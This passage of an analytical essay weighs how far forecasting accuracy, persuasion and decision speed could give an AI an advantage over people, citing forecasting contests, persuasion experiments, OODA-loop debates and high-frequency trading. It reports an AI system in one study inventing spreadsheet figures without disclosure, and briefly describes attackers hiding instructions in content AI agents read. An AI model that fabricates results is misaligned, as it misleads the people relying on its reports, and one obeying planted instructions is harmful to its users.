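With random shocks, even perfect knowledge of the present barely extends the forecast, because most of the error comes from shocks that haven't happened yet. Reducing σ helps far more. If half of each day's apparent shock comes from events the forecaster doesn't know about, such as a rival's sales promotions, learning about them halves σ and extends the horizon from about 100 days to about 400. An AI's advantage would therefore depend on how much of what people take for noise is really ignorance, which Yan and Rahal think nobody can determine.

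A mistaken trend makes errors grow in a third way. In *Model error and sequential data assimilation. A deterministic formulation* (2008), errors follow the square-root rule when a model's faults act like fresh random shocks, but at first grow in proportion to time when the fault is constant. Someone who overestimates a company's growth by 1 point a day is wrong by 10 points after ten days. Halving that mistake doubles the horizon, which is a larger gain than under the logarithmic rule.

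It is hard to tell which of these patterns fits a given market or government. ChaosBook reports only limited success in applying chaos theory to the noisy systems that matter in economics and the life sciences, because it has proved very difficult to separate chaos from outside noise. Noise also does not always follow the square-root rule. Boffetta and colleagues discuss a model sandpile that is not chaotic, since small differences between two piles shrink if both receive the same grains in the same places. But if one grain lands on a neighbouring spot instead, the piles can become very different within a few avalanches.

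### What is a longer range worth?

The value of seeing further depends on how a contest rewards it. Suppose two shipping firms compete for $2.1 million in business before a storm closes a port. Errors in their forecasts double every day. Firm B's starting error is half as large as firm A's, so it can see the storm 11 days ahead instead of 10.

If customers divide their orders in proportion to how much warning each firm can give, A earns $1 million and B earns $1.1 million. But if the whole profit depends on leasing the only spare warehouse, B leases it first and earns all $2.1 million. If B's starting error were a thousand times smaller than A's, B could see the storm 20 days ahead, and its earnings from divided orders would rise to $1.4 million. It would earn $2.1 million from the warehouse, the same as with a one-day lead.

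Logarithmic returns therefore greatly reduce the value of better forecasting when rewards rise gradually with accuracy, but reduce it much less when the first to foresee an event takes the whole reward. Both kinds of reward exist in real contests. A patent generally goes to the first applicant, while a consultant whose forecasts are slightly better may earn slightly more.

The warehouse example leaves out the time needed to act. If arranging the lease takes 15 days, a forecast 10 or 11 days ahead is useless to both firms, while one 20 days ahead is worth the whole prize. If B spends a day discussing its forecast, it loses its one-day lead. A firm that already owns a warehouse may not need a long forecast at all. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* pointed out that, in general, the more someone can control what happens, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts.

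It also leaves out luck. If chance shifts the day on which each firm spots the storm, typically by about three days either way, a firm with a one-day lead is first only about 59 percent of the time, while a firm with a ten-day lead is first about 99 percent of the time. So even when the winner takes everything, an AI would need a lead that is large compared with the noise to be reliably first, and under exponential error growth each additional day of lead requires halving the error again.

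## Do AI systems forecast better than people, and at what range?

An AI needs a lead over people that is large compared with the noise, and forecasting contests let us measure its current lead. Researchers have scored human forecasts of world events since the 1980s, and in the past few years AI systems have begun answering the same kinds of questions.

### The Brier score

Most of these contests use the Brier score or something similar. A forecaster states a probability f that an event will happen, and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The score is (f − x)², averaged over many questions, and lower is better. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who puts a 90 percent chance on an event. The score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81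 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent always scores 0.25.

A little algebra separates noise from skill in this score. Suppose an event's chance of happening, given everything that anyone could know, is p. A forecaster who says f can expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Here p(1 − p) is noise and (f − p)² is the forecaster's error, so better forecasting can reduce only the second. If the chance is 70 percent, a perfect forecaster can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 60 percent can expect 0.22. Small differences in Brier scores can therefore reflect fairly large differences in judgement. A forecaster who is 14 percentage points off on every question can expect to score only 0.02 worse than a perfect one.

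### How far ahead can people see?

In the early 2010s, US intelligence agencies sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments on world events. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, whose team won, describe their method in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). Each year they picked the top performers, called them superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. For two years in a row, the superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average after they were selected, as they would have if their earlier success had mainly been luck.

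The tournaments used a version of the Brier score that counts the errors on both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. In AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a score of 0.32 is roughly the middle of the field, and a forecaster would get it by saying 80 percent and being right 80 percent of the time. The best superforecasters scored about 0.13, equivalent to saying 93 percent and being right 93 percent of the time.

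According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Both groups were people working largely from public information, so there was much room to improve on ordinary human forecasts even before AI systems began forecasting.

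There is less evidence about forecasts made years ahead. Tetlock's earlier project, *Expert Political Judgment*, asked specialists and outsiders about events up to five years away. Accuracy fell with distance, and how fast it fell depended on the region, period and subject. Specialists struggled to do better than people from other fields, and they had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past frequencies for changes in leadership, policy and economic indicators.

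Tetlock and colleagues later scored some forecasts from the same project that reached much further. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about secessions and border changes. They chose these subjects, which change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. The table shows the Brier scores and the score from always predicting that nothing will change.

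| Range | Nuclear: no change | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: specialists | Borders: no change | Borders: generalists | Borders: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists beat generalists by 0.03 at both 10 and 25 years, although Barak and Edelman expect such an advantage to disappear at long range. On borders, specialists had no advantage at any range.

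A follow-up commentary by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, used a slightly different measure, which is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to a case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. As the forecast range grew from 5 to 25 years, nuclear specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The commentary discusses political scientist Daniel Treisman's suggestion that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough for some people to see but not so regular that everyone does. A specialist can check whether a country has what it needs to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many unrelated reasons.

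The evidence is slight. Only three countries in the nuclear set (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers, and they account for much of the specialists' advantage. Over 25 years, specialists gave each of these countries a 71 to 75 percent chance and generalists gave each 51 to 54 percent, but specialists also gave Iran 52 percent. Forecasters had to answer quickly on a scale with steps of ten points, and 65 percent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these faults and present the study as a way to start a conversation.

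### AI systems against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock works with, runs ForecastBench, a test that constantly adds new questions. Epoch AI, another research organisation, points out that AI systems cannot have seen the answers in training because the events have not happened yet. The test has two types of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from public records of things like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. "Market" questions come from prediction sites such as Polymarket and more often concern one-off events.

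In October 2025, superforecasters still predicted better than language models. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) gives them a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a survey of eleven analyses, puts the best language model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.101. The median member of the public had already fallen behind, dropping from second place to 22nd within a year.

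By July 2026, the best AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares superforecasters with the leading systems, from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41 percent of the time (p = 0.41). For the other systems, the p-value was between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, and 17 entries were ahead of superforecasters on an early ranking that used only dataset questions.

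The institute describes this as parity and does not claim that AI is ahead. It warns that the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, is more critical. Its article *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that people and AI systems answered entirely different questions. Some of the superforecasters the company consulted for *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also argued that several AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

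The objection about the frozen baseline is a good one, and the baseline is also small. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's code, reports that the superforecasters' score is based on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions, with each group given half the weight. The 57 market questions, which call for the most judgement, therefore determine half of the score.

Some of the AI systems' accuracy may come from copying the crowd, since entrants are allowed to look up a market's current price and start from that. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests leading methods on 400 past ForecastBench questions against a rule that copies the crowd's estimate or, for dataset questions, uses past frequencies. Only one method, the researchers' own, beat this rule by a statistically significant margin overall. An AI that mostly copies the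 crowd is about as accurate as the crowd, but it has no advantage over a rival who can read the same price.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems and people more directly by having them answer the same questions in the same months. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 automated forecasters, or bots, answered 297 questions (Metaculus, 2026). Ten of the site's best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of them, and the bots could not see their answers. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. All the questions resolved between January and May, so the range was a few months at most.

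Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten leading bots and those of the ten Pros, then compared the two teams using a score based on the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros were slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. For an event that happened and that the Pros had given a 60 percent chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it roughly 49 percent, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it roughly 59 percent.

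The improvement was not steady. Metaculus had reported scores of −11.3 and −8.9 for the last two quarters of 2024, before the fall to −20. Each score was based on about a hundred shared questions, so much of this movement could be luck, but the final jump is probably too large to be luck alone.

The spring 2026 bots did worse than the Pros on 63 yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and nine multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but better on 21 questions that asked for a number (3.47). Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small groups of questions. When it ranked bots and Pros individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot.

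A few months later, on 5 September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had done so, Hindustan Times reported. Bots also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants had predicted things such as whether an American state would restrict data centres and what a barrel of oil would cost. The winning bot's maker, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

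The Cup is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros, because anyone can enter and the best human forecasters may not have. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. The scoring also rewards staying close to the truth for longer, which should favour a bot that can update its forecast whenever the news changes.

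The same forecaster thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. A bot can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. People could in principle match this advantage in information and effort if they had the time, and it does not show that the bots understand politics better.

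### Questions that a planner would need to answer

Ordinary forecasting questions are about what will happen. A planner also needs answers to conditional questions, which are about what will happen if it takes one action instead of another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems may be weaker at these. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems were still worse than the top superforecasters, though they had no new measurement.

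Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose a forecaster is right that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins the next election. This may be true only because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already weak. If so, helping the government win would not prevent the recession. An AI that planned to influence events would need to distinguish causes from correlations and allow for how its own actions and forecasts change what it is predicting. The institute is testing this with a strategy computer game, where researchers can reload a position, change one thing and see what happens.

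People and AI systems also forecast AI progress poorly and have repeatedly underestimated it. Astral Codex Ten mentions that top forecasters had recently given AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics within the year. An AI planning years ahead in competition with other AI systems would need to forecast that progress.

### Are people already close to the limit?

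In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasting has a high irreducible error, meaning error due to noise, and that people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

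In terms of the Brier score, the claim is that for trained people the noise p(1 − p) is large and the error (f − p)² is already small. The best evidence for a claim of this kind comes from a study of children's lives. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families to predict six outcomes for children at age fifteen, including school grades, material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The data covered each child from birth to age nine, with almost 13,000 variables.

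The teams could use any method, and many used complex machine learning. The best models explained about 20 percent of the variation between families in grades and hardship, and about 5 percent in the other four outcomes. The best complex models were only slightly better than a simple model the organisers made with four variables, three describing the mother when the child was born and one describing the child at age nine. The teams' errors depended far more on the family than on the method, so nearly every model predicted some children's outcomes badly.

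This shows that extra computing power helps little when the data don't contain the answer. The outcomes themselves may not be random, though, because the records might omit things that matter, such as a teacher who took an interest in the child. A few thousand families is also a small sample for machine learning.

Forecasting contests have not yet refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. It was about trained people, especially in teams, and the best AI systems have matched such forecasters but not clearly beaten them. Beating the entrants to an open competition is not enough to refute it. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, counts their claims about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have refuted or soon will, which is premature for forecasting.

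Their explanation is harder to assess, because we would see parity whether AI systems had run into a limit or were passing through the human level as they improved, and we can't tell which from the contests so far. If the limit is real, scores should level off over the next few tournaments. The large gap between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters is some reason to doubt the explanation, since before anyone had identified superforecasters, experienced observers might well have thought that ordinary forecasters were close to the limit.

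### Persuasion

The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor is stronger for persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group talked about something unrelated.

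The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views 8.3 points more than the control conversations did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI's lead was 8.2 points over randomly chosen members of the public and 5.9 points over professional canvassers. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as AI's average.

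The researchers then tried to remove the AI's lead. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap only to 4.1 points. Next, they limited the AI to the debaters' message length and pace, about 50 words every 90 seconds instead of almost 300 words at once. The gap between the AI and the coached debaters fell to zero.

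AI's advantage came from producing more text faster. At full speed it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted how much people changed their minds. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

AI also raised more money than human canvassers did. After talking to an AI or a canvasser, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

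These results contradict the idea that skilled people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in short text conversations. They don't directly test the prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice and giving a few pence to a children's charity requires very little. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and experienced politicians or salespeople might have done better than debaters.

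Much of the effect also disappeared with time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but was still statistically significant. A new donation decision four and a half months later showed no detectable effect.

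### Where is there a margin?

For forecasts up to about four months ahead, the best AI systems are clearly better than ordinary people and about as good as the best human teams. The results against the Pros are consistent with AI being a little better or somewhat worse. No contest has yet shown AI to be clearly better than the best people at any range.

Competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough for anyone to check how well they predict events several years ahead. Yann Riviere, who forecasts for the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge at that range. Old predictions are of limited help because people often worded them too vaguely to score, according to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The nuclear specialists' results suggest that knowledge can give an advantage 25 years ahead on some subjects, and an AI might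 have more of that knowledge than any specialist, but this is speculation.

AI forecasting is much faster and cheaper than human forecasting. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the AI's customer can act about a week earlier.

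## Why does acting faster help when nobody can see far ahead?

A forecasting team that gathers its facts on one Monday and acts on them the next Monday in effect has to forecast a week ahead, while an AI that answers in ten minutes has to forecast only ten minutes ahead.

Anyone who acts on information has to predict how the world will change between their last observation and their action. A shorter decision cycle, the time from observing a change to acting on it, leaves less to predict. Goalkeepers facing a penalty kick often choose a side before they can tell where the ball is going, because a dive takes about as long as the ball's flight. A goalkeeper who could cross the goal in a tenth of a second could wait to see where the ball was going before moving.

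### Acting on old information

Suppose two parties track the same situation with equally good instruments, and the error in their predictions doubles every 10 seconds. The slow party takes 60 seconds from observing to acting, and the fast party takes 1 second. By the time each acts, the slow party's error has grown by a factor of 2⁶ = 64, and the fast party's by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07. Neither can predict five minutes ahead, because the error would grow about a billionfold. The fast party doesn't need to predict that far, since it can observe the situation again every second and adjust.

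The slow party would need a starting error about 60 times smaller to make up for its delay through more precise measurement, because how far ahead it can predict grows only with the logarithm of its precision.

If the uncertainty comes from random shocks, it grows with the square root of time. A party that takes a minute to act then has about √60, or roughly 8, times the error of one that takes a second, assuming both start with a nearly perfect picture. Better measurement can't close this gap. If their instruments are off by ten times as much as a typical one-second shock, the slow party's error is only about a quarter larger than the fast party's.

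The table shows how the advantage depends on volatility when errors grow exponentially. Errors are given as multiples of the starting error and capped at 1,000, which I assume is the error of someone who ignores current conditions and relies on the historical average.

| Uncertainty doubles every | Error after 60 seconds | Error after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 minute | 2 | 1.01 |
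| 10 seconds | 64 | 1.07 |
| 1 second | 1,000 | 2 |
| 0.05 seconds | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Being 60 times faster gives almost no advantage in the calmest case. Speed helps more as volatility rises, until the situation changes too quickly even for the faster party and both have to rely on the average.

A losing side that makes a conflict chaotic again hurts an opponent with a long, elaborate plan. But if the opponent's main advantage is deciding faster, moderate chaos increases that advantage. People facing a faster AI might do better to keep events calm.

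Acting faster also lets a party decide later. Suppose sealed bids for a contract are due at 5 p.m. on Friday. A committee that needs three days to prepare its bid must stop collecting information on Tuesday, while an AI that needs ten minutes can keep collecting it until 4:50 on Friday. The AI's bid can therefore reflect almost three more days of news.

### Trading speed for foresight or force

In the discussion of Heninger's pinball post, one commenter suggested that speed, prediction quality and force can substitute for one another. For example, someone who reaches a burning wastepaper basket within seconds can put it out with a jug of water, while someone who arrives ten minutes later may need a fire engine. Someone who had predicted the fire could have prevented it by moving the candle that started it.

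A simple formula shows how the substitution works. Suppose a problem starts at size δ and doubles every D seconds until somebody corrects it after t seconds. By then its size is

δ × 2^(t/D).

Better prediction makes δ smaller, greater speed makes t smaller, and greater force lets someone correct a larger problem. If the problem doubles every 10 seconds (D) and someone acts after 60 seconds (t), it has grown to 64δ. Someone who can correct only 32δ could fix the problem by halving δ, acting 10 seconds sooner or doubling their force.

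The commenter's examples come from engineering. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if nothing held it in place. Engineers contain it with control systems that are very fast but not very sophisticated. Rapidly vibrating a pendulum's pivot can also keep the pendulum upside down, without any sensing or prediction.

Acting faster can help even against an opponent whose moves are unpredictable. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random will lose only a third of the rounds on average, even to the best psychologist. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay, describes a robotic hand that uses a high-speed camera to watch the person's hand form a shape, then makes the shape that beats it. The person may lose every round, although nobody could have predicted their choices. The robot is cheating, but rules offer little protection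 in a real conflict. Concealment offers more, because the robot would do no better than chance if both players made their shapes inside closed boxes.

The formula also shows where the substitution stops working. Cutting the cycle from 60 seconds to 50 halves the size of the problem, but cutting it from 1 second to zero shrinks the problem by only 7 percent. A party that is already fast therefore has to improve its predictions or find more force. Some force is always necessary. An AI that notices a crack in a dam within a second is no better off than a person who notices it after a minute if neither can repair it.

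### Boyd's loop

Military writers usually credit John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, with the idea that a short decision cycle is an advantage. He described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. Orienting means making sense of observations in the light of experience and training. According to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, the aim is to "turn inside" the opponent's cycle, so that the opponent has to start observing again before finishing a response.

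In Boyd's account, the faster side causes much of the change that makes its opponent's information out of date. A pilot who turns again while an enemy is still reacting to the first turn makes that reaction useless. The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, which *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles* quotes, attributes to Boyd the stronger claim that the faster side's advantage increases with each decision cycle until events overwhelm the enemy.

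Suppose one side acts every 10 minutes and the other every 30. The slower side's information is about three enemy moves out of date, and this delay is the same in the tenth hour as in the first. The slower side's position gets steadily worse only if the exchanges it loses also make it weaker or slower, for example because it loses radar stations.

Another criticism is that large organisations don't work in loops. The British officer Jim Storr pointed out that an army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, which implies a loop of at least 36 hours. Divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster than that, because they observed, interpreted and acted continuously and made formal decisions only occasionally. Storr concluded that getting inside the enemy's decision cycle was a deeply flawed idea. His example shows that nobody can measure an AI's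 advantage over a government by dividing one cycle length by another. But it doesn't refute the simpler point about old information, since a division that observes continuously can still act on reports that are hours out of date.

*Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, raises the question of how widely the loop applies. Boyd developed it for duels between fighter pilots in symmetrical circumstances. The pilots can see each other and have the same goal, and one manoeuvre may decide the fight. A contest between an AI and a state would rarely meet these conditions.

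Boyd's admirers reply that critics often reduce his idea to speed. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* stresses that he cared about tempo relative to the opponent's, rather than just acting faster. On this reading, a slow side can still have the advantage if its opponent is slower.

### How fast are current AI systems?

Chip clock speeds are a misleading measure of how fast AI thinks, according to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, because a chip does no useful computation in a single cycle. Just reading from the fastest memory on one common AI chip takes about 30 cycles. People sometimes overlook this and infer that AI thinks millions of times faster than they do, because chips run at about a billion cycles per second while brain cells fire at most about a hundred times per second.

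A better measure is how quickly a language model writes. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. In *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (2026), Yu and Nathan, two OpenAI engineers, put the speed of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 at roughly 65 tokens per second. That is about 2,900 words per minute, while people speak at about 150. By August 2026, OpenAI was offering a few customers its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed (OpenAI, *Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). Amazon claims up to 2,200 tokens per second for its Ergo model, which would be about a novel every minute (Computertrends, *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*).

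The most intelligent models are usually not the fastest. In a July 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, none of the four fastest models was among the four most intelligent.

Writing quickly is also different from reacting quickly. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026), language models playing a shooting game took between 0.65 and 13.3 seconds per decision, while a tiny model trained only for the game took 0.03 seconds. A person can press a button within about a quarter of a second of seeing a light. So an AI can react much faster than people, but the language models in this test, which have much wider knowledge than the tiny model, were slower than people.

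According to *System1-Arena* (2026), most ordinary tests of AI models pause the environment while the model decides, so a model that takes 13 seconds is not penalized for the delay. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) instead used a fighting game that kept running. Larger models generally gave better answers but took longer, and the researchers improved results by matching the model's size and numerical precision to the time available.

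For a planner, speed on whole tasks matters more than either of these measures. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 people and four AI systems on 16 office tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page. On tasks that both completed successfully, the AI systems took 88.3 percent less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast, but their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower.

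Failures reduce the speed advantage but don't always remove it. Suppose a person always finishes a task in an hour, and an AI takes seven minutes but succeeds only half the time. If the AI tries again after each failure, it needs two attempts on average and is still more than four times faster. This works only if someone can recognise the failures. When one AI system in the study could not read some scanned bills, it invented plausible figures and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so.

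The systems in that study are now old. METR, which measures AI capabilities, has tested newer ones on software tasks. It finds that they are typically several times faster than skilled people on tasks they complete, partly because they need fewer steps and look up less (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR does not publish exact times, which vary greatly with the set-up. The experts it compared them with were new to each project, and someone who already knew the project would probably have been quicker.

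METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", is based on how long tasks take human experts, not how long they take an AI. An AI with a 16-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert 16 hours. When AI systems succeed, they are usually much faster than people, according to one of the main researchers in METR (2026).

### Waiting for the physical world

Whole tasks speed up less than writing does because much of a task isn't writing. OpenAI had this problem with its coding assistant, Codex, which sends dozens of requests to a model per job. When models wrote 65 tokens per second, the time OpenAI's other software took to handle each request was hardly noticeable, but at nearly 1,000 tokens per second it became a bottleneck. Engineers then kept a connection open instead of resending the whole conversation each time. Yu and Nathan report that this and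 other fixes made such jobs 40 percent faster from start to finish.

Suppose a cycle consists of 1 hour of thinking and 9 hours of waiting for something physical, such as a chemical reaction. If thinking became infinitely fast, the cycle would still take 9 hours instead of 10, so it would be only 10/9, or 1.11, times faster. In general, if thinking takes up a share p of the cycle and becomes s times faster, the whole cycle becomes

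1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the proportions were reversed, with 9 hours of thinking and 1 of waiting, infinitely fast thinking would make the cycle ten times faster.

Vaccines are an extreme case. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it 11 months later. Instant design would have shortened the time to authorisation by less than 1 percent. Trials and manufacturing took up much of the rest. Someone who didn't care about safety could skip the trials but would still have to make the product.

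An AI's speed advantage should therefore be largest in computer networks, where a cycle involves little waiting, and smaller in laboratories, construction and elections. Faster thinking can still help in slow fields, since a better-chosen experiment may make several others unnecessary. OpenAI says that its researchers used to start experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, and that the fast version of its model lets them do several rounds in a working day. It gives no measurements, and the gain presumably comes from experiments that did not take long to run.

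Future systems may be much faster still. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* speculates that a program that took a fast system 1.5 seconds to write might eventually take about 10 milliseconds. The essay also doubts that anyone would need complicated programs that quickly. This fits the bottleneck calculation, in which speeding up thinking changes little once thinking is only a small part of the cycle.

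### When speed brings nothing, or does harm

Speed gives no advantage in information if nothing relevant changes between the earlier decision and the later one. Two engineers choosing the thickness of a bridge's supports face the same river whether they decide in a minute or a month. The faster engineer could use the spare time to compare more designs and choose a better one, but that separate advantage disappears if the slower engineer has already found the best design.

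Acting quickly can be worse than waiting. If a shower's water takes ten seconds to travel from the tap, someone who adjusts the tap every second will turn it ten times before feeling the effect of the first turn, and the water will probably end up too hot and then too cold. Someone who adjusts it every fifteen seconds will be comfortable sooner. Control engineers know this problem well, and it applies equally to a government or an AI that reacts to a policy's results before the policy has had time to work.

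Acting faster also means making more mistakes in the same amount of time. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a person who makes 10 decisions an hour makes one mistake every ten hours, while a system that makes 10,000 an hour makes 100 mistakes every hour. If people need an hour to notice the problem and stop it, they will have 100 mistakes to undo, and some may build on earlier ones. Companies that trade shares automatically have lost a lot of money this way.

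An opponent can cause such mistakes deliberately. AI agents have to read web pages, emails and files that other people wrote, and attackers can hide instructions in them. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, which applies Boyd's loop to AI, warns that the loop's speed is irrelevant when an adversary controls what the AI sees. A faster loop also leaves less time to check whether the information is genuine. A slower opponent might therefore try to deceive an AI, which would act on the false information before anyone on its side had looked at it.

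## What does high-frequency trading show about speed in an unpredictable market?

Stock exchange records are some of the best evidence of what a speed advantage is worth, because nobody can reliably predict share prices far ahead, computers and people trade in the same market, and exchanges record the time of every order. High-frequency trading firms run programs that react within thousandths or even millionths of a second and seldom hold a position for long. If acting faster helps when nobody can see far ahead, these firms' results should show it.

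### A trade between Chicago and New York

Latency arbitrage means profiting from the delay, or latency, before a price catches up with a change elsewhere. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, compared two investments that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices. One is a futures contract (an agreement about a later purchase) that trades in Chicago, and the other is a fund that trades in New York. Their prices move almost exactly together over a minute, but over a hundredth of a second in 2011, the correlation between them was only 0.09, where 1 would mean moving in step and 0 no relation.

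Suppose the futures price rises by 0.25 index points, the smallest step it can take. For a few milliseconds the fund in New York still trades at its old price. A trader buys 500 shares of the fund, which match one futures contract, and sells one contract in Chicago. Each market has a small gap between the price for buyers and the price for sellers, and the trader gives up half of each gap, or 0.175 points in total. Once the fund catches up, the trader is ahead by

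0.25 − 0.175 = 0.075 points.

A point is worth $50 per contract, so the profit is $3.75 per contract, or about $49 on an average-sized opportunity of 13 contracts.

The trader only had to notice that one price had moved and the other had not, and everyone with a direct feed from the exchanges could see this at almost the same moment. The trade required no prediction about the American economy, or even about the next second, because if the index now falls, the loss on the fund and the gain on the contract cancel.

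Budish and colleagues searched the exchanges' records from 2005 to 2011 for trades like this. They ignored any opportunity shorter than 4 milliseconds, because light takes about that long to travel between the two cities. That left about 890 opportunities on an average day. The average one was worth $92, but half were worth $16 or less. In 99.99 percent of cases the gap closed as expected. Budish and colleagues estimated that the opportunities in this one pair of investments were worth about $75 million a year.

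### Shorter opportunities, same profit

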